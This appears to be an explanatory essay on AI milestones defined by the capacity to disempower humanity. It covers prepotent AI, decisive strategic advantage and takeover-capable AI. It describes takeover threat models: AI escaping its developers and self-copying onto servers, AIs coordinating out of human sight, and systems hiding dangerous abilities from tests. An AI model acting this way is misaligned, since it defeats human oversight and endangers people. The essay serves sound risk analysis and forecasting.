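# Defining AI milestones by the capacity to disempower humanity

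## What it means for AI to be able to disempower humanity

Forecasters who study artificial intelligence (AI) usually work with milestones, which are events that people can give a date or probability in advance and could recognise if they happened. Examples include a program beating the best human Go players and machines becoming able to do every paid job. Most milestones for advanced AI compare machines with human workers or human minds, but some forecasters have proposed milestones based on what AI could do to human control of the world. Disempowerment here means humanity's lasting loss of the ability to steer its own future, whether or not people survive. Disempowerment-capable AI is a general term for AI that could cause that loss under stated conditions, whether or not it ever tries.

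Similar wordings of an AI milestone can produce forecasts decades apart. AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, has asked about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and about machines that could do the same for every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median answers to these two questions were 69 years apart in a 2023 survey.

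Sarma and colleagues at the research organisation RAND also distinguish three events that forecasters often treat as one. First, an AI system with some capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then people use it widely. Finally, its effects on productivity, labour markets or national security become large enough to measure. When American factories switched to electricity, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption, though software can spread much faster. A milestone about the capacity to disempower humanity belongs to the first event, because a system could be dangerous before it has any customers.

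### Milestones that compare AI with people

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) traces the phrase to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud; Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in more economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

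There is no agreed test for AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition. By some definitions, AGI had arrived years earlier. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) cites Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who announced its arrival in a 2023 essay with Peter Norvig. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions, so he considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, and the early language models general but not very good. On a stricter measure, which compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, the 2025 model GPT-5 scored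 57 percent.

Surveys of researchers tend to use the term "high-level machine intelligence", which has two definitions. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) asked about AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2017) set a much higher bar, requiring that unaided machines do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reproduces a reminder from that survey telling respondents to leave out tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think about feasibility, not adoption.

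Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and described several ways AI could qualify. It might do all the work of human scientists in developing a world-changing technology, or do the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment in 2016 for about what human workers cost. AI used for surveillance or autonomous weapons might also cause a change that large. An AI system could therefore be transformative because of its abilities in a few domains, without being AGI.

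Superintelligence, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's sense, is an intellect that far exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly every domain of interest.

### Why tie a milestone to danger?

These milestones can mislead people who are worried about humans losing control. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) complains that terms such as human-level AI and AGI focus most of the concern on systems that are human-like or very general. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, similarly decline to start from superintelligence, because AI could threaten humanity's survival without having all of the abilities in Bostrom's definition. They look for smaller sets of abilities that would be enough, and build their own concept, prepotent AI, around effects that humans cannot stop.

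Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, likewise requires only that AI outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring great power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. Conversely, Sarma and colleagues note that a system might count as AGI on an economic definition and still lack the independent pursuit of goals that worries safety researchers.

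Transformative AI looks more promising as a milestone, since Karnofsky defined it by its effect on the world. But AI that disempowered humanity would count as transformative because it had done so. Carlsmith says in a footnote that this sort of transformation is the result of disempowerment, not its cause. A milestone gives no warning if people can recognise it only after they have lost control.

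Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date to forecast is the point of no return, which comes before the takeover, when people who want to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so. In one of his examples, a superhuman system is still locked away, but rivals will soon build and release their own, nobody knows how to make such systems safe, and there is no time left to convince the rivals. In another, AI is good at little except persuasion, and has made politics so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously. The AI in the second example is far from AGI and some way from being able to seize power, so the point of no return and the date AI reaches a capability threshold can be quite different.

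A milestone based on danger is hard to check. Prediction platforms already have to narrow AGI to something verifiable before they can ask about it. The capacity to disempower humanity is even harder to verify, because nobody can observe it directly without letting the AI try. Evidence has to come from tests of particular skills, and AI companies have moved in that direction. In their safety frameworks, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all call for stronger precautions when a model shows specific dangerous capabilities, whatever its general intelligence. Carlsmith doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. He deliberately sets his own threshold low and accepts that it will include some systems that pose little threat.

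### Power to and power over

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Bales (2024) distinguishes two kinds of power that an argument about AI can easily conflate. "Power to" is the capacity to do a wide range of things, which money or a useful technology can provide. "Power over" is the ability to get people to do what they would not otherwise have done. Having power over people does not always disempower them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides on training and positions with the team's consent and for its good. Bales calls illegitimate power over people "domination".

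Bales names two further kinds of loss people could suffer. Incapacitation is the loss of the power to build a decent life, for example by getting food and shelter or forming social ties. Disenfranchisement is the loss of human influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, whether humans previously exercised that influence through democracy or through a dictator's whims. Disempowerment, as forecasts on this subject use the term, is closest to disenfranchisement but must also be lasting.

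An AI system can gain power to do things without gaining power over humans. The argument that humans will lose power because AI systems will gain it overlooks this distinction. It assumes that AI systems will gain power because power helps with almost any goal, and that one party's gain is always another's loss. But the power that helps with almost any goal is power to, and only power over others requires someone to lose power. Suppose that a researcher discovers a cure for cancer. The researcher becomes rich and can do more than before, and so can the cured patients. If an AI system made the discovery and kept the proceeds, its power would grow in the same way without necessarily reducing anyone else's.

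Something must therefore connect the AI's gain to a human loss, and Bales considers several possibilities. Some resources are scarce, or easier to steal than to produce, so AI systems that acquire them may leave people with less. AI systems might also control humans, either to use their labour or to keep them from shutting the systems down. Or they might change the physical world in ways that make it less suitable for people. How much control a system has reason to seek depends heavily on the scope of its goals. A system whose goal is to give sound advice on one stock trade within the next minute has little use for control of civilisation, while one that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, could always use more control.

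Seeking control of humans also makes sense for an AI system only within a certain range of ability. A weak system could not gain control, and a very strong one might neither need human labour nor be threatened by human resistance. Bales calls the range in between a Goldilocks zone and leaves open whether it exists. Even within that range, a system might do better by trading with people than by forcing them, since people would fight back, perhaps with AI systems of their own. Disempowering people by taking their resources does not depend on a Goldilocks zone, because a system with insatiable needs could take what people live on even if they were useless and harmless to it.

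Bales concludes that radical disempowerment follows only from very strong assumptions about AI's abilities and goals, and he finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative. He takes it as given that AI systems seek power and asks what would follow, whereas a capability milestone can leave their motives out. In both cases, the total wealth or skill of AI systems is a poor measure of their capacity to disempower anyone unless we also know what humans would have left.

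### Disempowerment, takeover and extinction

AI takeover is disempowerment in which AI systems end up holding the power. Bales uses the term more narrowly, for cases where AI systems actively seize power. Disempowerment can also happen without a takeover. A group of people might use AI to seize power from everybody else, or AI might make the world so complex that humans can no longer understand it well enough to shape it.

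Disempowerment also does not require anybody to die. In one of Bales's scenarios, humans keep most of the Earth's resources and a flourishing society, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy in which humans have no say. He classes this as disenfranchisement but does not insist that it counts as disempowerment. He thinks disenfranchisement would still make extinction more likely, because many decisions would no longer be made by people who care whether humanity continues. Extinction would almost certainly end human influence, although people could conceivably leave behind a plan for machines to carry out.

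Critch and Krueger add an odd case in which humanity might die out even though it could have prevented its extinction right up to the end. Humans would already have lost the power to stop AI from transforming the Earth, but they would still have the power to survive the change. Carlsmith separates the claim that AI will permanently disempower nearly everyone from the claim that this would be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second.

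### Six blanks in any definition

Two people who both say that AI can now disempower humanity may mean very different things. One may mean that a single model could do it without human allies, against governments that know what it is doing. The other may mean that all the AI systems on Earth could do it, in a world that has already given them control of its armies and factories. Anyone defining disempowerment-capable AI, or a narrower kind such as takeover-capable AI, therefore has to specify six things. The list is meant for comparing definitions, and none of the works above sets it out in this form.

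1. Which AI, or which group of AIs, acts? For Critch and Krueger an AI system is any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate or have the same maker. Counting all the world's AI together puts the threshold much earlier than counting single models.

2. With whose help? AI systems might act alone, hire people, deceive them or find willing allies. The case for takeover that Bales examines includes the premise that humans will voluntarily hand AI systems a good deal of power. With enough human help even a modest system could play a part in a takeover, and at some point the capability belongs to the helpers.

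3. Against which defences? Countermeasures are everything humans do to prevent, detect or stop a takeover, from computer security to shutting down data centres. Carlsmith observes that the link between skill at a task and real-world power can shift as technology and society change. An AI system might therefore cross the threshold one year and fall below it the next, without any change in the system, because people had improved their defences.

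4. With what chance of success? "Could" stretches from a freak accident to near certainty. A definition that requires one chance in a thousand and a definition that requires even odds describe different milestones, possibly years apart.

5. Over what period? A seizure of power within days gives people little time to respond. One that takes decades gives them more, but AI would improve in the meantime, and the systems that finished the job might be far more capable than those that began it. Kokotajlo allows that human influence might drain away over several years, and that the process may already have started.

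6. How permanent must the result be? If malware paralysed every government for a month, humanity could recover. Bales raises the possibility that an AI system would control humans only while it passed through the Goldilocks zone, and would leave them to their own devices once they could neither help nor threaten it.

Carlsmith's premise about disempowerment specifies some of these. It counts the power-seeking of many AI systems together and requires a permanent result for nearly all of humanity, and the rest of his argument sets a deadline of 2070. The premise doesn't specify how much help the systems get from humans or what defences they face. It doesn't need to, because he is predicting what will happen, and events will determine both. A forecaster would have to specify them to turn his prediction into a capability milestone.

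## Prepotent AI, defined by impact and unstoppability

Critch and Krueger's definition of prepotent AI answers only some of these six questions. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, they call an AI system or technology prepotent if its deployment would transform humanity's habitat, currently the Earth, at least as much as humanity has, and if humanity could not stop the transformation. "Prepotent" is an existing English word meaning very powerful or predominant. The paper describes, for AI researchers, twenty-nine directions of technical work that might help prevent human extinction. Critch and Krueger wanted a concept that would still apply if the methods of building AI changed.

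The definition is about what would happen if a system were deployed, so a system still in the laboratory can be prepotent even if it has changed nothing. *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, written for an online forum, uses "development" where the original has "deployment", which would mean that merely building the system would have to transform the Earth. The definition also concerns what a system would do, rather than what it could do if it tried. An AI system that could overrun the planet but would reliably only answer questions about chess would not be prepotent.

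The word "would" also makes no allowance for uncertainty. Someone might think there is a 30 percent chance that a system would transform the Earth unstoppably, but Critch and Krueger don't give a probability above which people should treat a system as prepotent.

### How much impact is enough?

The impact clause requires effects at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Critch and Krueger describe this as roughly the same condition as transformative AI. Read literally, it is harder to meet, because Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI requires an impact comparable to only one such revolution. Nobody has a unit for measuring either, so the difference may not matter much in practice.

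A bigger uncertainty is what the AI must affect. The definition mentions humanity's habitat, but the explanation of that clause refers more loosely to effects on the world. Suppose AI systems seized every government and kept the planet's farms, cities and climate as they were. The political change would be enormous and perhaps irreversible, with hardly any change to the habitat. This would be an AI takeover, but it is unclear whether the systems would be prepotent.

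### What would count as stopping it?

Critch and Krueger call a transformation unstoppable if no group of humans alive at the same time could stop or reverse it, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed that they should. Assuming agreement sets aside the political obstacles of a real emergency, in which some governments would refuse to act, some companies would profit from delay, and some people would not believe the emergency was real. A system is prepotent only if people would fail to stop or reverse the transformation it causes even without those obstacles.

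Something can be stoppable by this standard even if people never manage to stop it. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a later classification of the risks AI poses to society, describes the fossil fuel industry as something humans built and now find very difficult to shut down or even regulate. But humanity could stop burning coal, oil and gas immediately if everyone agreed to, though the consequences would be terrible. An AI industry in the same position would not be prepotent, even if there were no political hope of such an agreement. Prepotence is therefore a late milestone, and people could lose any realistic chance of controlling AI well before it.

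*ARCHES*, Critch's short web page introducing the report, defines prepotent AI more loosely, as transformative AI that is "impossible or very difficult" for coordinated humans to turn off. "Very difficult" covers much that the full definition excludes, including the AI equivalent of the fossil fuel industry. The looser version also refers to turning a system off rather than stopping its effects, which may continue without it.

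The phrase "reverse or stop" also seems to make prepotence depend on how quickly an AI system does its damage. If a system stripped half the world's land of forests and soil before people switched it off, they would have stopped the transformation even though they could not restore the land, so the system would apparently not be prepotent. A system that did the same irreversible damage in an hour would apparently be prepotent, because the transformation would be over before people could stop it.

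Critch and Krueger also don't specify in what sense people must be unable to stop a system. If cutting one particular cable would stop it, but nobody knew which cable, agreeing to cut it would not help. An assessor would probably have to treat that system as unstoppable.

Under the definition, changing the nature of the impact does not count as stopping it. If machines were spreading across the continents and people persuaded them to take the deserts first and the farmland last, the outcome would be much better for a while, but the machines would still be spreading. Humans could therefore keep some influence over a prepotent system. That influence might be enough to steer its impact, so prepotence does not quite guarantee disempowerment.

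### Capabilities that might be enough

Critch and Krueger think prepotent AI is probably physically possible, because there is no obvious reason why evolution would have made humans as good at controlling their surroundings as anything can be. They give three examples of capabilities that might make a system prepotent.

Technological autonomy is the ability to do original research and engineering better than the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals working together. A system with this ability might build other systems that are prepotent, if its priorities called for it. It might also be prepotent itself, if it expanded its work in the physical world in ways that humans could not contend with. Other animals have been similarly unable to contend with human expansion since humans industrialised.

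Replication speed is an AI system's ability to copy itself and consume the Earth's resources too quickly for civilisation to intervene. The comparison is with a virus that kills a large animal. The virus takes the animal's cells apart for materials to make more viruses, and the animal's death is a side effect. The virus isn't more intelligent than its host in any ordinary sense, and only has to solve the narrow problem of getting past the immune system. The comparison makes a good case that general intelligence is unnecessary, but it makes replication look easier than it would be for AI. Cells already contain the machinery for making viruses, while an AI system would first need control of mines, factories and power stations, or something that did their job.

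Social acumen is the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. As evidence that language can be this powerful, Critch and Krueger cite the Holocaust, which they attribute in large part to one man's highly influential speech and writing at a time of unrest. Hitler's words helped cause a catastrophe, but they took effect through a party, an army and a state, and other countries defeated him. The example is better evidence that persuasion can lead to millions of deaths than that it can make anyone unstoppable.

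None of this gives forecasters a threshold. Replication counts when it is too fast for humans to intervene, so finding that speed requires first estimating how quickly humans could respond.

### From transformative to unsurvivable

Prepotent AI is a subset of transformative AI, and unsurvivable AI is a subset of prepotent AI. An AI system is unsurvivable if deploying it would create conditions in which the human species cannot survive. Critch and Krueger also call such systems misaligned prepotent AI, or MPAI. Alignment generally means that a system behaves well by the values of some person or group, and survival is a very low standard for that. A prepotent system that kept a few thousand people alive in cages would not be misaligned by this definition. Critch and Krueger chose survival as the threshold because it is a fairly concrete goal that people with very different values can agree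 on.

They use "extinctive AI" for AI that leads humanity to an extinction that humanity could have prevented at every point, and they place such systems strictly between prepotent and unsurvivable AI. This seems to leave out systems that are never prepotent, because people could stop their transformation of the Earth at any time if they agreed to. Humanity might die out because of such a system too.

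A deployment event happens when someone deploys a system that belongs to one of these categories, or when a system already in use comes to belong to one. After a transformative deployment event, a huge change is coming, but people may be able to stop or undo it. After a prepotent deployment event they can't, though they may still be able to influence its direction. After an MPAI deployment event, they can no longer prevent extinction. Because each category contains the next, the events can only come in this order. The time between the transformative and prepotent events, when people could see the change coming and still stop it, could be decades, or no time at all if a system were prepotent on release.

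Critch and Krueger give an example of a system that becomes prepotent after release. Group A deploys a powerful AI system to manage an online platform for machine learning. The system lacks a crucial cognitive ability, so it is not prepotent. At about the same time, Group B publishes an open-source algorithm. Group A's system learns about the algorithm, uses it to acquire the missing ability and becomes prepotent. Neither group built a prepotent system, and safety reviewers looking at either project alone might have found nothing wrong.

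An AI system could also become prepotent without changing. If a war destroyed much of humanity's resources or its ability to coordinate, people might no longer be able to stop a system that they could have stopped before the war.

### Prepotence that nobody recognises

Developers might deploy a system without realising that it is prepotent or will become so, which Critch and Krueger call unrecognized prepotence. The system could already be prepotent before release, if the developers didn't check or checked and got the wrong answer. Or it could become prepotent after release, if they weren't monitoring what it did or were monitoring it but didn't realise it had become prepotent.

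Unrecognized prepotence also makes extinction more likely, because the developers will have planned their safety work for a weaker system. Precautions that are adequate for a product people can withdraw may be useless if withdrawal is impossible.

A system's own behaviour might also hide what it can do. If developers repeatedly discard versions that show dangerous abilities, some of the versions they keep may be harmless, but others may have the same abilities without showing them. The developers would then have unintentionally selected for concealment. A system that can plan and reason about people might also learn that tests could prevent it from achieving its assigned objective, and work around them. Critch and Krueger note that describing either process doesn't require attributing intentions to the system. They think that avoiding unrecognized prepotence requires a rigorous scientific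 theory of when a system is or might become prepotent, and that the theory must allow for systems that systematically obscure the answer.

### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. When a developer publishes the weights, people around the world download copies that the developer can never recall. This irreversibility is easy to confuse with prepotence.

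The unstoppability clause concerns a technology's impact, not its existence. If copies of a model survived on thousands of hard drives, its release would be irreversible, but the model would not be prepotent if people could stop its effects by repairing the software it attacks, shutting down the data centres that run it or arresting the people who use it for crime. Conversely, a model's effects could continue after it was switched off. A company might keep the only copy in one building and be able to turn it off reliably, but do so a day after the model had released self-copying machines that nobody could stop.

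Published weights can still make prepotence more likely. Stopping the effects of a model that anyone can run takes continual effort, and humanity could become too weak or divided to keep it up. Other systems may also draw on what has been published, as Group A's system did. Critch and Krueger use the term "AI pollution" for the build-up of public algorithms and hardware that are safe separately but might be dangerous in combination. They want assessments of what is publicly available to consider possible combinations.

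### A guardian nobody can switch off

An AI system that cured diseases, prevented wars and kept everyone fed would still be prepotent if no human effort could shut it down, because the definition doesn't require the transformation to be bad. It would not be misaligned in the sense of MPAI, because people would survive. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) quotes a podcast interview in which Critch uses a similar case to separate control from alignment, since an AI system might look after people without letting them control it.

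A harder case is a guardian that would stop if everyone asked it to, but that nobody could force to stop. Critch and Krueger don't discuss this case directly, but they distinguish instruction, telling an AI system what to do, from control, being able to keep or regain command of a situation when instructions fail. Unplugging a machine is a form of control because it overrides every other instruction. People could instruct the guardian but not control it. The guardian is therefore prepotent if "the ability to stop" requires being able to force it to stop, but not if asking successfully is enough. The stricter reading is safer, because on the looser one humanity could stop the system only as long as it kept obeying.

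### Many systems and no owner

Critch and Krueger count a collection of AI systems as a system, so a group can be prepotent even if none of its members is. Their main example is an economy of autonomous corporations, in which people first set up companies to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more efficient, and later companies take on mining, oil drilling and forestry. If some combination of these companies could sustain and expand an economy without humans, people would have nothing left to bargain with. No single person or organisation would have decided to deploy this economy. The deployment event would therefore be the moment when it became unstoppable, and perhaps nobody would notice.

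Critch developed the idea in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published in 2021. In its main story, software automates the work of managers, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind. Automated firms in materials, construction, utilities and precision manufacturing begin to trade with one another in a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. People enjoy cheap goods for years. By the time they are certain that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are too widespread and well defended to stop, and people depend on them for basic needs.

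Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, or with banks that adapt instead of falling behind, and it ends the same way. Competition keeps the process going whichever company takes each step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. Shutting down one company would do little, because its competitors would take over its business.

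The production web is less clearly prepotent. In the version where banks adapt, governments cannot find a way to shut it down without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. If those people also agreed to a shutdown, humanity might win. Critch and Russell retell the story with a less certain ending. In the best case, people organise a shutdown and suffer decades of economic dislocation, and possibly famine. In the worst case, they fight the companies or die before mounting a defence. As long as the best case remains possible, the web is not prepotent by the full definition, though it fits Critch's looser version.

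The unanimity condition therefore fits poorly with the danger that most concerns Critch in these stories, that people will fail to agree until it is too late. It works better for a single system that overpowers everyone. A forecaster interested in many systems would do better to ask whether humans, with the disagreements they are likely to have, could stop those systems.

### Would prepotent AI kill everyone?

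Critch and Krueger argue that a prepotent AI system would probably cause human extinction unless people made an effort to prevent this. People need oxygen, liquid water, complex food, air and water free of many poisons, and a narrow range of temperatures, air pressures and radiation levels. Machines already operate under the sea, in space and on Mars. Most possible states of the Earth would therefore kill people and leave machines running. A prepotent system would by definition change the Earth on a global scale, and people could not correct the change if it went wrong. Any particular way of dying may be unlikely, but there are many of them. Critch and Krueger call this the Human Fragility Argument and compare deploying an arbitrary prepotent system to landing on an arbitrary planet.

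Suppose, for illustration, that human life depends on ten conditions and that a transformation has an independent 10 percent chance of ruining each one. The probability that all ten survive is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. Extinction is then more likely than not, even though each condition on its own would probably survive.

But the chances would probably not be independent. A system that protected human life at all would have reason to protect the air, the water and the food supply together, and one that was indifferent to human life might neglect them all. Most of the risk would then depend on whether the system protected people, and counting the conditions for survival doesn't help estimate how likely that is.

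The comparison with planets has a similar weakness. Nothing selects planets for habitability, whereas people choose which AI systems to build and start with an Earth that already supports them. Humanity has already transformed the Earth as much as the impact clause requires, and there are now billions of people. One could reply that humans all need the same air and food and notice when these run short, while machines may not. Even so, a large transformation makes extinction likely only if nothing keeps it within limits that people can survive.

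Critch and Krueger largely accept this. They say the danger depends on the distribution that prepotent systems would come from, which in turn depends on how hard people work on safety, and they decline to estimate it. They mention Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which implies that complex, tightly connected systems are likely to fail catastrophically. They also mention research on highly reliable organisations, which has found that well-managed hazardous systems can run for decades without an incident. But a prepotent system would have to stay safe indefinitely.

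The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the Berkeley centre where Critch worked, made a stronger claim when it announced the report in *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)”* (2020). It described prepotence as enough to pose a "substantial (arguably inevitable)" existential threat. The fragility argument gives people a reason to treat prepotent AI as deadly until someone shows otherwise, but it doesn't show that the threat is inevitable.

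### Can people avoid prepotent AI, and should they?

In the podcast interview quoted in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, Critch concludes from human frailty that people shouldn't build prepotent AI. He compares the conditions people live in to settings on a row of knobs, and says that once humans can no longer turn the knobs, nothing guarantees the settings will suit them. Critch and Krueger ask why anyone would take the risk when people could build highly beneficial AI that is not prepotent.

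One objection is that a permanent ban on prepotent AI would defeat itself. Somebody would have to enforce it everywhere, against every government and company. An institution able to do that, probably with AI systems doing the monitoring, would itself seem prepotent, because it would shape the whole future and nobody could defy it.

The unanimity condition provides a good reply. An institution can be too strong for any one country and still be stoppable by humanity as a whole. If its monitoring systems shut down whenever enough governments agreed to it, they would not be prepotent. This arrangement is not contradictory, but the rule would be hard to design, because a shutdown that any one government could trigger would make the ban worthless, and one that needed everybody's consent might never happen. Two research directions in ARCHES bear on this problem. One is about shutting systems down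 and handing over their work, and the other is about sharing control over whether a system runs.

Prepotence might also be desirable. An AI system that obeys its owners is a weapon for them, and people will be tempted to use it for small, rash purposes because they expect to be able to undo the results. The builders of a prepotent system would know that they had only one chance, so they would have to take its values seriously. But if they don't recognise that the system is prepotent, they will be no more careful than with any other product, and if they are racing a competitor, they may not be careful even when they do. This argument still has some force when the people who can turn the system off are themselves the danger. A system that only a dictator can stop is not prepotent, but everyone else is still at risk from it.

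*The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* raises but does not answer the question of whether a superintelligence could fail to be prepotent. If every superintelligence would be prepotent, avoiding prepotent AI would require avoiding superintelligence too.

### The term since 2020

Readers of the report took up the word in 2020, but Critch has organised later work around other ideas. Critch and Russell use a decision tree much like the one in ARCHES, which sorts disasters by whether one team was responsible and what that team knew. Their tree replaces unrecognized prepotence with AI that turns out "bigger than expected", for example through a leak from a laboratory or a surprisingly addictive open-source product. This category is much broader, since the harm need only reach the scale of a society and people may well be able to stop it.

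The idea of a self-sustaining machine economy has stayed in use more than the term "prepotent AI". Critch returns to it in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024) under the name "industrial dehumanization", in which industries gradually automate until they can support an economy without people, and humanity dies as a result. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a future in which robots gain legal rights, come to outnumber human voters and consumers, and cover farmland with solar panels because that pays better than growing food. Some people resist violently, but by then the machines are too strong for them. The taxonomy sorts such futures by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who, rather than by when humans lost the ability to stop them.

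## Takeover-capable AI and decisive strategic advantage

Prepotence concerns the effects that deploying a system would have on the Earth. Other definitions are based on whether AI could win a contest for control of the world. Many writers on AI relied on this idea before Bostrom defined it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He says an AI system has a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) if its technology and other advantages are great enough for it to achieve "complete world domination".

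A DSA depends on the state of the world as well as on its holder. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The holder could also be a government. Some security writers think that if the United States alone had powerful AI, it might upset the balance of nuclear deterrence and gain a DSA.

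It is hard to say whether anyone has ever had a decisive strategic advantage. In 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had only a few. If it had attacked Soviet cities at once and replaced its bombs quickly, it might have dominated the world. But the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory and army to Germany, so the destruction of a few more cities might not have defeated it. Historians at least know roughly what both sides had in 1945, while a forecaster judging a future AI system would have much less information.

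An AI system could also cause a catastrophe without achieving world domination. A system that destroyed humanity and itself in the same attack would not have had a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, because it would not have dominated the world. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) proposes a lower threshold, a major strategic advantage, which is "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". A system with this advantage might act too early and kill hundreds of millions of people without winning control. Or it might act only to gain more freedom and protection against stronger AI systems. Humanity could recover from a failed attack, so a major strategic advantage is a milestone for catastrophe rather than for disempowerment.

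### One AI alone, or several together

Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, uses "decisive strategic advantage" more loosely, to mean roughly that AI could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. He examines the common claim that people will have to get AI alignment right on the first critical try, with no chance to learn from failure. He takes that try to begin when AI first has such an advantage. Until then, people are safe from a takeover because any attempt would fail, but afterward their safety depends on AI choosing not to attempt one.

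People may not know when they have reached this point. They sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. Carlsmith thinks the real worry about AI is that such practice might not teach people enough, for example because AI systems would be working against efforts to find out what the systems want.

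A single AI agent has a unilateral decisive strategic advantage if it could take over without the cooperation of any other AI agent. Carlsmith thinks people can and should try to keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one system, so that no AI ever gains this advantage. That would be difficult if a system could copy or improve itself very quickly, or if it started far ahead of everything else.

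A set of AI agents has a coordination DSA if its members can coordinate and could take over by working together. This is harder to prevent than a DSA held by a single agent, because people will probably use AI to defend against AI. A company attacked by a superhuman hacker may need a superhuman system to protect its network, and a country facing an army run by AI may need one of its own. Suppose only agents B, C and D can keep agent A in check. No agent could then take over alone, but the four might be able to do it together.

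AI systems that could take over together might still be unable to coordinate, for example because they can't communicate without people noticing. Carlsmith considers research on preventing coordination a neglected line of defence. People could also rely less on AI agents by using AI that doesn't pursue goals, tools whose behaviour they can verify, or technologies that favour defenders. He still thinks some set of agents will probably have a coordination DSA eventually if AI development continues unabated. A forecaster could therefore consistently believe that no single system will ever be able to take over and that the world's AI systems will soon be able to do it together.

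Humans are already in a similar position. No individual could take over the world without other people's help, but some large groups perhaps could. Carlsmith asks how much of our comfort with this comes from the groups' good values and how much from other obstacles to a takeover, which might not stop AI systems.

AI agents might also disempower humanity without coordinating. For example, one agent could escape from an AI company and copy itself onto servers in one country, while another independently does the same in a different country. If this happened often enough, people might be unable to contain them, even if the agents were fighting one another. Carlsmith calls this a correlation DSA and distinguishes cases by how close together in time the attempts would have to be.

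If AI agents could defeat humanity only by all rebelling at the same instant, the danger would be small, because that would require an extraordinary coincidence. The danger is greater if rebellions within days or weeks of each other would be enough. A war or natural disaster might give many agents a good opportunity at once. One agent's rebellion might also prompt others to join, because they hope to share in the gains or expect to be worse off if it fails. If attempts spread over a long period would be enough, the timing would need to coincide even less, but people would have more time to deal with each attempt. If two escapes were six months apart, people might have fully recovered from the first before the second began.

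These versions leave open how likely a takeover has to be. People who argue that AI is dangerous usually assume that a system with a DSA could take over easily, in many ways, and with a very high chance of success. By that standard, a system with a one in four chance of taking over the world would not have a DSA, though few people would want it deployed.

### A 25 percent chance, with no rivals

Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has proposed a milestone with a lower threshold, takeover-capable AI. He first defined it as AI with more than a 25 percent chance of taking over if it tries, assuming no other actor has access to powerful AI.

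The takeover can be indirect. An AI system might escape, build a more powerful system that it controls, and use that system to take over. It might also help its developers seize power, or ally with an adversary of the United States. The assumption about other actors presumably keeps the threshold from depending on how many rivals have good AI on a particular date.

A commenter objected that AI might already be takeover-capable under this definition. Suppose a leading AI company, or a country hostile to the United States, somehow knew that nobody else would ever have powerful AI. It could keep improving its systems without competition until its advantage over everyone else was enormous. It might well have more than a 25 percent chance of taking over the world, even if the model it started with was not very dangerous. That chance would come mostly from the assumed lack of competitors rather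 than from the starting model's capabilities.

One could reply that the existing model would be a tool in this scenario, not a partner in the takeover. The definition would then depend on when a tool becomes a partner, which is no easier to decide. The commenter suggested a better fix, requiring that the original AI system itself end up holding the power. Humans could still help it, perhaps wrongly believing that it was assisting them. This requirement would clearly have excluded the AI of the time, but also any AI that helped its developers seize power, which Greenblatt seemed to want to include.

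### Asking what a stolen or uncontrolled model would change

The commenter also proposed replacing the definition with two questions: when would it be catastrophic for an adversary to steal a model, and when would it be catastrophic for a model to seek power without anyone controlling it? Each question comes with a test that compares the probability of an AI-assisted takeover in two possible futures.

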